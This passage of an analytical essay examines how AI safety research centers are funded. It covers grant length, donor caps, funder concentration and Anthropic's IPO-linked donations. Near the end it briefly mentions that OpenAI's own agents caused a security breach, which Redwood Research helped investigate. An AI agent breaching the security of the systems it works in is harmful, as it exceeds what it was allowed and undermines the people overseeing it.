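The Ford Foundation's BUILD program was closer in form to CSET's founding grant than any funding in biology was. It gave social justice organizations in many countries five years of general support, plus money to improve their finances, management and staffing. *Longitudinal evaluation of BUILD* (Dwyer-Voss, Bisiaux and colleagues, 2025) draws on survey answers from 110 of the 289 recipients and interviews with the leaders of 27. The recipients' median budget was $2.3 million, about what CHAI's second grant provided each year, but BUILD typically paid for only 18 percent of a recipient's budget.

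In the survey, 83 percent of organizations said BUILD had contributed to their impact "to a large extent". The share was 97 percent among those that got more than 30 percent of their budget from BUILD and 78 percent among the rest.

The answers about staff were less enthusiastic, at least in the United States, where only 38 percent of recipients said BUILD had helped them keep and develop staff and 40 percent said it had helped with continuity of leadership. Among recipients in poorer regions, which have fewer funders of this kind, the shares were 54 and 75 percent. All these figures are recipients' opinions about whether the money helped, and they don't measure how many staff stayed.

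Ford commissioned the evaluation, which had no comparison group without BUILD grants. Only five respondents knew that they would get nothing more from Ford. Many of the others had a new Ford grant or were waiting to hear about one, which gave them a reason to answer favorably.

BUILD grantees' complaints are more informative than their praise. In 2024, 38 percent said that uncertainty about future funding had disrupted their planning, up from 25 percent in 2021. Thirty percent said they couldn't sustain the growth BUILD had paid for, though some organizations may have given both answers. More than half of those whose grants began in 2019 still didn't know in early 2024 what would follow when the grants ended that year. One organization that got about a fifth of its budget from BUILD said it couldn't tell whether to hire.

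Some recipients of Ford's five-year grants began to cut back in the third year because they didn't know what would come next. A center's staff may care less about the length of a grant than about how early the funder decides on the next one. CSET did unusually well by that measure in 2021, when it got new money 29 months before its old grant was due to end.

Dwyer-Voss and colleagues also reported that the flexibility of BUILD's money often mattered more to recipients than the amount. They didn't compare BUILD's five-year flexible grants with one-year flexible grants or five-year restricted ones, so this doesn't show how much the length mattered. Ford has since ended BUILD and plans to include flexible support in most of its other grants, according to Devex's *The Ford Foundation's BUILD initiative is over, but its influence isn't*. If some of those grants are shorter, Ford could compare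 them with BUILD's to learn how much difference the five-year term made.

*New Attitudes, Old Practices* (Buteau, Marotta and colleagues, 2020), a Center for Effective Philanthropy study, surveyed 212 nonprofit leaders shortly before the pandemic. The questions covered length and flexibility together, as general support for two years or more. Of the leaders who described the benefits of such support, 66 percent mentioned planning, 30 percent the chance to focus on their work and 26 percent investment in staff. One leader found it "incredibly difficult" to hire people with only 12 months of guaranteed money and sometimes offered only temporary jobs. Ford also paid for this study, which, like the BUILD evaluation, relied on people who would naturally prefer more generous grants.

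The same study shows how unusual CSET's terms were. Over ten years, 57 percent of the foundation grants in the Center's data lasted more than one year and 21 percent were general support, but only 12.4 percent were both. That is close to the 12 percent expected if foundations decided the two terms separately (0.57 × 0.21). General support grants were therefore about as likely as other grants to last more than one year, and a center that gets one of these terms still has to ask for the other.

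The size of a grant also matters. In an earlier study by the Center, the median grant for general operating support was $50,000, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Nearly Half of Large Foundations Shun Unrestricted Grants, Study Finds*. A research center couldn't hire one experienced person with that amount, no matter how many years it had to spend it.

### Industry pay and government jobs

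Biologists who lost their funding usually had worse options than AI researchers do. Tham and colleagues found no lasting increase in the number who went to work in American industry. AI researchers can often earn far more at a company, so a funding gap might harm their careers less but harm the center more. They could leave as soon as funding looked uncertain and would have little reason to return once it resumed.

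Long funding can't do much to keep a researcher whom a company really wants. In an invented example, a center pays $150,000 and a company offers $450,000. The center's grant has a 30 percent chance of ending in two years, and losing the job would cost the researcher six months' pay, or $75,000. A longer grant that removed this risk would be worth about $22,500 to the researcher, while the company would pay an extra $300,000 in the first year alone. The risk would have to be many times worse for job security to offset the difference in salary. Ai2 lost much of its best-known team to Microsoft in a year when all its programs were fully funded.

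The length of funding should matter more to people who aren't choosing between the center and a company. Someone who wants to do public-interest research may compare a two-year contract at CHAI with a professorship, or a job at CSET with a permanent post in government. The salaries in these comparisons are closer, so a few more years of security could decide the matter. Long funding may therefore affect who applies more than it affects how long the most sought-after researchers stay. Myers and Tham similarly concluded that the design of grants influences who seeks them much more than it influences what people do once they have the money.

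A staff departure can be a success for CSET, as Jason Matheny's move to the White House showed, because part of the center's job is to send people on to other institutions. By August 2021, other former staff worked in Congress and at Stanford, and some people were serving as fellows in Congress and the executive branch while still on CSET's staff.

CSET's turnover rate would be hard to interpret without knowing why people left and what jobs they took. An analyst who goes to the National Security Council after three productive years is a good result for the funder, but one who takes the first available job after ten months because the grant is about to end is a loss, even if that job is also in government. Long funding should reduce the second kind of departure and might increase the first. It also makes temporary government posts easier to arrange, because staff are more willing to go for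 a year if they expect a job at the center when they return.

Public information about contracts at other AI centers is too scattered to properly test the effect of funding length. FHI lost people steadily after Oxford froze hiring, but its contracts were short partly because Oxford made it hard to dismiss anyone. The fixed-term posts at Cambridge's center on existential risk involve teaching as well as research. Neither case shows what would have happened to the same people under longer funding.

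A useful study would compare researchers of similar ability at several centers, recording their pay, when their contracts and grants ended, any offers from companies, and where they went. Departures clustered in the last year of each grant would suggest that funding length affects whether people stay. If people left mostly when companies were hiring, a center would do better to spend its money on salaries.

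### The case for short grants

AI changes so quickly that a plan written today may be out of date in two years, and a center with five years of guaranteed money might carry on with that plan anyway. A funder that decides every year or two can move its money to a better idea or team.

Foundation leaders partly share this view. Buteau and colleagues also surveyed 168 foundation chief executives, who most often rated single-year grants better than multiyear ones for letting a foundation respond to new opportunities. For everything else they were asked about, they most often rated multiyear grants equally good or better. But these were opinions about the foundation's flexibility, and nobody measured whether grantees on short grants adapted faster.

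The experiment by Myers and Tham provides slightly better evidence. Professors with longer grants cared less about speed but were no more likely to focus on accuracy. That would be a drawback for a center whose advice is useful only before a government makes a decision. HHMI's scientists also took more risks but had no visible advantage for the first three years, so a donor who expects AGI within three years might pay for their failures without ever seeing a breakthrough.

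Short grants also have drawbacks. If renewal takes six to eight months, a director on two-year grants spends a quarter to a third of each grant period negotiating the next one. Staff also have an incentive to choose projects that will look good when the grant comes up for renewal. In a fast-moving field, that could make a center slower to change direction, because dropping a nearly finished project for a more urgent one would leave it with nothing to show at renewal.

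Part of the argument for short grants also supports flexible ones, since a center can change direction in the middle of a five-year grant if the money isn't tied to particular projects. In the BUILD survey, 84 percent of recipients said the program had helped them adapt their strategy or programs to unexpected events. One recipient, the civil rights organization NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund, kept its staffing steady early in the pandemic because it had reliable money from BUILD and had built up a reserve. With a one-year project grant, it would probably have had to get its funder's permission or find new money first.

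If a center refuses to change, flexible money doesn't help, and the funder needs a way out. It could get one without making short grants by committing three years of general support and deciding each year whether to add another. The funder could then start to leave in any year, and the center would always have at least two years' notice. Researchers would have less time to recover from an early failure than HHMI's researchers had, but staff would not spend the last months of every grant wondering whether to look for other jobs.

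## Could another funder replace the main donor?

Two years' notice helps a center only if another funder can take over in that time. In July 2026 Jack Lewars, who advises major donors, proposed testing whether any other funder could pay more than half of a center's budget if its main funder withdrew. Lewars thought that many organizations funded by Coefficient Giving would fail this test. A field may have a dozen funders and still depend on one, so counting them can hide the problem.

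Judging by size alone, a center like CHAI could probably have found another funder to replace its main donor in 2025. A center like CSET would have struggled to do so that year, but it might be able to in 2026 if the newer funders give as much as people expect and want to support a think tank.

### What the funders give

| Funder | AI safety giving in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Basis of the 2026 figure |
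|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion | Estimate |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | Estimate: twice the total for January to June |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million | Estimate: part of the $1 billion it plans to give to all causes |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million | Its own plan |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million | Middle of its planned range of $20 million to $40 million |
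| Lightcone Commons | None | $20 million | Estimate |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million | Estimate |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | About $10 million | About $10 million | Estimate: it raised $30 million over three years |
| Manifund, BlueDot Impact and the Long-Term Future Fund | About $9 million | About $13 million | Estimates |

The 2025 figures are rough too. Coefficient's figure covers only public grants and includes a fund for global catastrophic risks in general. Longview mostly advises wealthy donors, so its total is largely their money. In 2025, the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, launched a fund for community groups but gave nothing to AI safety.

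On these figures, Coefficient's share of the total falls from 72 percent in 2025 to 56 percent in 2026, although some money is counted twice because funders also give through one another. Lewars wrote that Coefficient gives at least ten times as much to AI safety as almost any other funder. In 2025, Longview was the only exception. In the 2026 estimates, Longview and the OpenAI Foundation each give at least a quarter as much as Coefficient.

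Most of these estimates date from the summer, and final totals for 2026 don't exist yet. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, warned in the *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that its AI giving might not rise much in 2026, because staff would spend time creating organizations that could absorb more money later. But the large commitments it has since publicized, to Resolution, Redwood Research, Epoch AI and Jacob Tsimerman's institute, come to more than $300 million, three-quarters of the 2025 figure. A total of $1 billion therefore looks possible, though recipients will spend some of that money over two or three years.

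### Whether CSET and CHAI would pass

CSET's grants averaged $15 million a year, so a new majority funder would have to give more than $7.5 million a year. That is about 2 percent of what Longview may direct in 2026, but it would have been an eighth of what Longview directed in 2025. It is also about 3 percent of the OpenAI Foundation's expected giving and a quarter of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's.

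CHAI is much easier to rescue. Its second five-year grant provided $2.4 million a year, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund could have covered half of that, $1.2 million, with less than 4 percent of its 2025 budget. But the fund's average grant that year was just under $400,000, so it would have to make an exception for CHAI.

A funder that can afford to support a center may still choose not to. CSET's list of donors for 2025 includes neither Longview nor the OpenAI Foundation, though a donor advised by Longview would presumably appear under their own name.

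The result also depends on why the main funder leaves. If Coefficient dropped only CSET, the other funders could consider rescuing one well-known center. If it left AI safety altogether, nearly every large center would fail the test at once. The other funders would face a gap of about $1 billion with less than $800 million of their own, most of which would already have other uses.

### What kind of money the newer funders offer

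A center that loses general support for several years needs more of the same, and the newer funders have promised little of it publicly.

According to its *Supporting Communities* (2026), the OpenAI Foundation gave $50 million in unrestricted grants to 163 nonprofits that October, an average of about $307,000 each. But those grants support community services, the arts and local journalism. The foundation says its AI Resilience program supports "practical technical solutions," which suits a technical center like CHAI better than a policy center like CSET. It hasn't published standard terms for that program's grants.

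Astralis Foundation is offering about $10 million, mainly as project grants, for work on how countries other than the United States and China can help make AI safe. Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, is helping to run the call for proposals, *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*. Most grants will be between $100,000 and $2 million. A $2 million grant would cover less than two months of a $15 million annual budget, and the center would have to spend it on the proposed project.

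Lightcone Commons, which the team behind LessWrong launched in 2026, lets several donors share the cost of a grant in proportion to how much each is giving in that round. If one donor is giving $30 million and another $10 million, and both want to support a $1 million project, they pay $750,000 and $250,000. Donors commit nothing in advance and can leave at any time. That makes it easy to join, but a center can't count money donors might give in the next round as runway.

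Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, focuses on academic research, and its $10 million AI safety program funded 27 grants. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund looks for urgent gaps, so it might help a center whose renewal is late. The Long-Term Future Fund usually gives $5,000 to $200,000 to individuals and new projects. Longview is the most likely of these funders to arrange a multiyear grant for a whole center, because it designs giving plans for rich donors, but it has not published how many of its grants are of this kind.

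Public and corporate money hasn't yet filled this gap either, even at Ai2.

### Why Coefficient wants more funders

Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (October 2025) argues for more donors, partly because Good Ventures won't fund some groups that Coefficient thinks deserve support, such as certain conservative organizations. Other funders can also correct Coefficient's mistakes. Coefficient admits that it was slow to expand its technical safety grants, and was glad that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund was already giving in that area.

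Coefficient also argues that policy groups need a mix of donors to be credible. For example, a conservative group benefits from donors who are known to be conservative, and a European group from European donors. CSET depends on officials trusting its advice, so it has a similar reason to avoid looking like one donor's think tank.

For these reasons, Coefficient believes it can usually offer outside donors opportunities that are two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grants. This is Coefficient's own estimate, and it has an interest in attracting donors, but its reasoning is plausible for work that Good Ventures can't or won't fund.

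Donors who follow Coefficient Giving's advice are only a partial safeguard, however. Coefficient reported that in 2025 it directed more than $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures, across all causes. Those donors could step in if Good Ventures left a field for its own reasons, as it did in 2024. But if Coefficient's staff decided that a center's work was poor, they would presumably give every donor the same advice.

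### How a cap on one donor works

According to Coefficient Giving, many of its top grantees want less than half of their money to come from any single source. This creates an implicit match, because a gift from another donor lets Good Ventures give more without exceeding its share. Coefficient has also occasionally offered formal one-to-one matches to encourage grantees to find new donors.

If the cap is c, as a share of the budget, and the other donors give a total of O, the largest possible budget is:

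budget = O ÷ (1 − c)

If the main funder's share of total funding is capped at 50 percent, each dollar from another donor lets the main funder add a dollar, or 67 cents if the cap is 40 percent.

A cap on each donor's share can also magnify the loss when a donor leaves. Suppose a center has a $10 million budget and won't accept more than 40 percent of it from any one donor. Its main funder gives $4 million, a second donor gives $3 million and three smaller donors give $1 million each. If the second donor leaves, the smaller donors still give $3 million, so the largest budget the cap allows is $5 million ($3 million ÷ 0.6). The main funder has to cut its grant from $4 million to $2 million, even if it would gladly give more, and the center loses $5 million in total.

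| | Main funder | Second donor | Smaller donors | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before anyone leaves | $4 million | $3 million | $3 million | $10 million |
| Second donor leaves | $2 million | None | $3 million | $5 million |
| Main funder leaves | None | $2 million | $3 million | $5 million |
| Second donor leaves, cap suspended | $4 million | None | $3 million | $7 million |

If the main funder leaves instead, the second donor's $3 million becomes half of what remains. That exceeds the cap, so the budget again falls to $5 million. This is still much more than the $2 million that would remain if a center without a cap lost a main funder who pays 80 percent of its $10 million budget.

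A cap therefore protects a center from its largest donor but makes it more vulnerable to losing the others. The center could avoid most of the extra damage by suspending the cap for a year or two after a donor leaves. In the example, the main funder could then keep giving $4 million, or temporarily give $7 million to preserve the whole budget. The center would be wise to arrange this before any donor leaves, because breaking its own rule in a crisis may make it look less independent than if it had never had the rule.

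A strict cap would also have prevented CSET from growing as it did. Hewlett paid CSET about $1 million a year early on. With a 40 percent cap and no other outside money, CSET's budget could have been only $1.7 million, with less than $700,000 of it from Open Philanthropy. A new center probably needs a main funder at first, but it could set a declining cap, say 90 percent in the first two years and 60 percent by the fifth, so that its managers begin raising money before the founding grant ends.

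A formal match doesn't always bring in new money. If Coefficient would have given a center $1 million anyway, offering it as a match adds nothing unless the offer persuades another donor to give. If no other donor gives, the center would also lose Coefficient's $1 million. A match works better on top of a base grant that the center will receive regardless.

### Several large grantmakers or one

Lewars would rather have two organizations the size of Coefficient than one twice as big. He mainly objects that a single program officer's uncertain judgment can decide whether a grantee survives. He has sat in strategy meetings where people asked what Coefficient would think of an idea. A center that plans by guessing its funder's views may drop good work that the funder would gladly have supported.

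He also thinks that separate organizations are better at catching one another's mistakes than colleagues in the same office. A scandal or financial loss at one large funder would do less damage if others could keep making grants. Grantmakers could also specialize. Deciding on a $100,000 grant to a new project requires a different process from deciding on $100 million, and small organizations can run out of money while they wait for a large funder's attention.

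Another reason is that large grantmakers may not be able to grow fast enough. Coefficient gave more than $1 billion across all causes in 2025, and GiveWell directed $418 million. Lewars doubts that a large grantmaker can do more than double its giving in a year, so he would expect the two to distribute at most about $2.8 billion combined in 2026. If donations from new AI wealth far exceed that, some of the money will have to wait or go elsewhere.

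Finding people to run the new organizations would be hard. Julian Hazell, a grantmaker at Coefficient, has estimated that only 30 to 60 people worldwide seriously evaluate AI safety grants. In late 2025 Coefficient's technical safety team had three grant investigators, who handled more than $140 million that year. A rival would probably start by hiring from Coefficient or Longview. If it hired people with the same views, centers would gain another source of money but not an independent assessment of their work.

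Lewars replies that the field can recruit from outside, for instance from the roughly 260,000 aid workers who recently lost their jobs. That sounds more promising for global health than for judging AI alignment research. New grantmakers would also need years to build a track record, and Lewars accepts that their early grants would probably be worse.

The shortage of grantmaking staff could be especially severe at the OpenAI Foundation. By one estimate, it had two people working on AI safety in 2026, compared with 70 at Coefficient. If it gives $250 million, that is $125 million per person, compared with about $14 million at Coefficient. Two people can give away that much only by making very large grants or relying on other people's evaluations. Large grants could suit established centers, which need less investigation than unknown groups, but a rushed funder may learn too little about a center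 to make the case for renewing its grant.

When a center has several funders, they also have to coordinate. Two of them may pay for the same thing by accident, or each may wait for the other to pay. Lightcone Commons tries to solve the second problem with a cost-sharing rule, for which donors pay a fee of 5 percent of their grants.

The most serious objection to having more funders is that a harmful project is more likely to find one willing to finance it. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse: when any one of several people can act alone, the most optimistic one decides. Suppose each funder independently has a 5 percent chance of approving a harmful project and a 60 percent chance of refusing a good one. Adding a second funder then raises the chance that a harmful project is funded from 5 to about 10 percent, and lowers the chance that a good one goes unfunded from 60 to 36 percent.

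| | One funder | Five funders, any one can pay | Five funders, two must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful project gets money | 5 percent | 23 percent | 2 percent |
| Good project gets nothing | 60 percent | 8 percent | 34 percent |

Five funders who each decide alone are far more likely than a single funder to finance a good project, but also more than four times as likely to finance a harmful one. If two of the five must approve a project, they do better than a single funder on both counts. Lewars similarly wants a handful of professional funders who share their assessments, and expects fewer than fifteen large ones. With fifteen funders, the chance that at least two would approve the harmful project is 17 percent, so requiring two approvals would no longer be enough.

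Real funders read the same research and ask the same experts, so they would share more mistakes than this example assumes. Requiring two approvals would also delay grants. For an established center, funders might only need to share their concerns before a large renewal. A new funder for CSET, for example, would want to know whether the center's record had eased Open Philanthropy's early worry about premature regulation.

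Lewars has declared a conflict of interest and advised readers to discount his argument accordingly. He founded Ultra Philanthropy, which advises major donors, and manages a small global health fund, so he could gain if donors spread their money among more advisers and funds. But Coefficient, which has the opposite interest, also wants more independent funders. Lewars and Coefficient disagree mainly about how much of the new money should bypass Coefficient.

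### What Anthropic's donors have promised and paid

The largest potential source of new funders is Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models, which listed on the stock market in November 2026. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) describes three ways its shares could become donations.

| Channel | Approximate value | When money could move |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion on November 23 | No timetable |
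| Employees' pledges and the company's matching shares | $70 billion on November 23 | Spring 2027 for many employees |
| Seven founders' pledge of 80 percent of their shares | $112 billion at the listing price | Partly from spring 2027, the rest by November 2027 |

Anthropic has put shares into the Public Benefit Fund but has announced few details of how it will govern the fund. About half the staff take part in the company's donation program. For each share pledged, the company adds three for longer-serving employees and one for newer ones. Employees can put their donations into donor-advised funds, which have no deadline for passing the money on to working charities.

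The founders' pledge is the least certain of the three. Anthropic's filing for the listing calls it voluntary and revocable, and the founders haven't settled the amounts, timing or recipients. Its value has also changed quickly, from about $38 billion in February to nearly $80 billion in late October, based on the last private share price (Sataua, 2026, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*). Three weeks later it was worth $112 billion, although the founders hadn't increased their pledge.

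Anthropic's known gifts are far smaller. The company has pledged $50 million to nonprofits in the San Francisco area, and the first $500,000 went to a food bank, a shelter and two other local groups. It has committed $200 million to work on AI's effects on jobs and $150 million to a fellowship that places young workers in nonprofits. It also gave $40 million to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, but Canelakes counts that gift as policy spending, not charity. A center could perhaps win some of the money for research on jobs, but none of these gifts is general support for an AI safety center.

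Berger expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both list their shares, according to Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*. If 1 percent of that money went to AI safety, it would match everything Coefficient publicly gave to the field in 2025.

But some donors will prefer other causes. AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) mentions global health and animal welfare. At least one founder plans to give to a government savings program for children. The article also quotes the historian Benjamin Soskis, who thinks few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe," but expects AI donors to feel more urgency than earlier ones.

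Even if employees give generously, their donations may come too late for some centers. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, more than a year after CHAI's second five-year grant and the long funding commitment to CSET were due to run out.

A policy center would also have to consider how Anthropic's money affects its reputation. An analyst who recommends rules for AI companies will be less persuasive if a fund owned by one of those companies pays most of the center's budget. Donations from employees' own money are a smaller problem, but the employees' shares still lose value if the center's advice hurts the company. Capping donations from any one source makes sense here, provided the center counts gifts from the company, its fund and its staff together.

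### When many funders own the same shares

Having three donors instead of one protects a center less if all three are rich because of AI shares, since a fall in those shares could hurt them all at once.

Funders' investments already overlap heavily in AI. The OpenAI Foundation's wealth is mostly its stake in OpenAI. Dustin Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, and he and Cari Tuna moved their stake to a nonprofit in 2025, as AsiaOne reported. Coefficient has promised future proceeds from AI and biosecurity investments to a charity that distributes mosquito nets, according to Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026). Austin Chen, who founded Manifund, suspects that Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, who pays for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, both have a lot of money in AI.

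The first question in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026) is how likely the leading AI companies are to lose something like 80 percent of their value within two years. One commenter reported that Claude put the chance at 10 percent, and the commenter would have guessed higher if anything. To illustrate the problem with that very rough estimate, suppose two donors each have a 10 percent chance of losing their fortunes. The chance that both do is 1 percent if the causes are unrelated, but close to 10 percent if both own mainly the same shares. Adding a third donor who owns those shares barely reduces that risk.

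After an 80 percent fall, the $144 billion in Anthropic's fund, its employees' pledges and its matching shares would still be worth about $29 billion, or about 70 times what Coefficient publicly gave to AI safety in 2025. The greater danger is that donors would stop making new commitments while they worked out what they could afford, as Open Philanthropy did after FTX failed. A year's pause could close a center.

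One of Chen's commenters suggested that this might not matter much, because a crash could mean that AI was advancing more slowly and safety funding was less urgent. That may be true if the whole industry slows down. But Anthropic's shares could also collapse because a competitor overtook it or a government shut it down, while other companies kept building more powerful systems. Centers would then lose money just when officials might want their advice.

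Stan argues that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on those companies' valuations. For example, Coefficient has funded Redwood Research, which helped investigate a security breach by OpenAI's own agents. A center that wants to avoid this dependence needs at least one large donor whose fortune comes from outside AI companies, such as the Hewlett Foundation or the Leverhulme Trust. Alternatively, an AI donor can sell shares while their price is high and give the center several years of money in cash, so that its funding for those years doesn't depend on the stock market.
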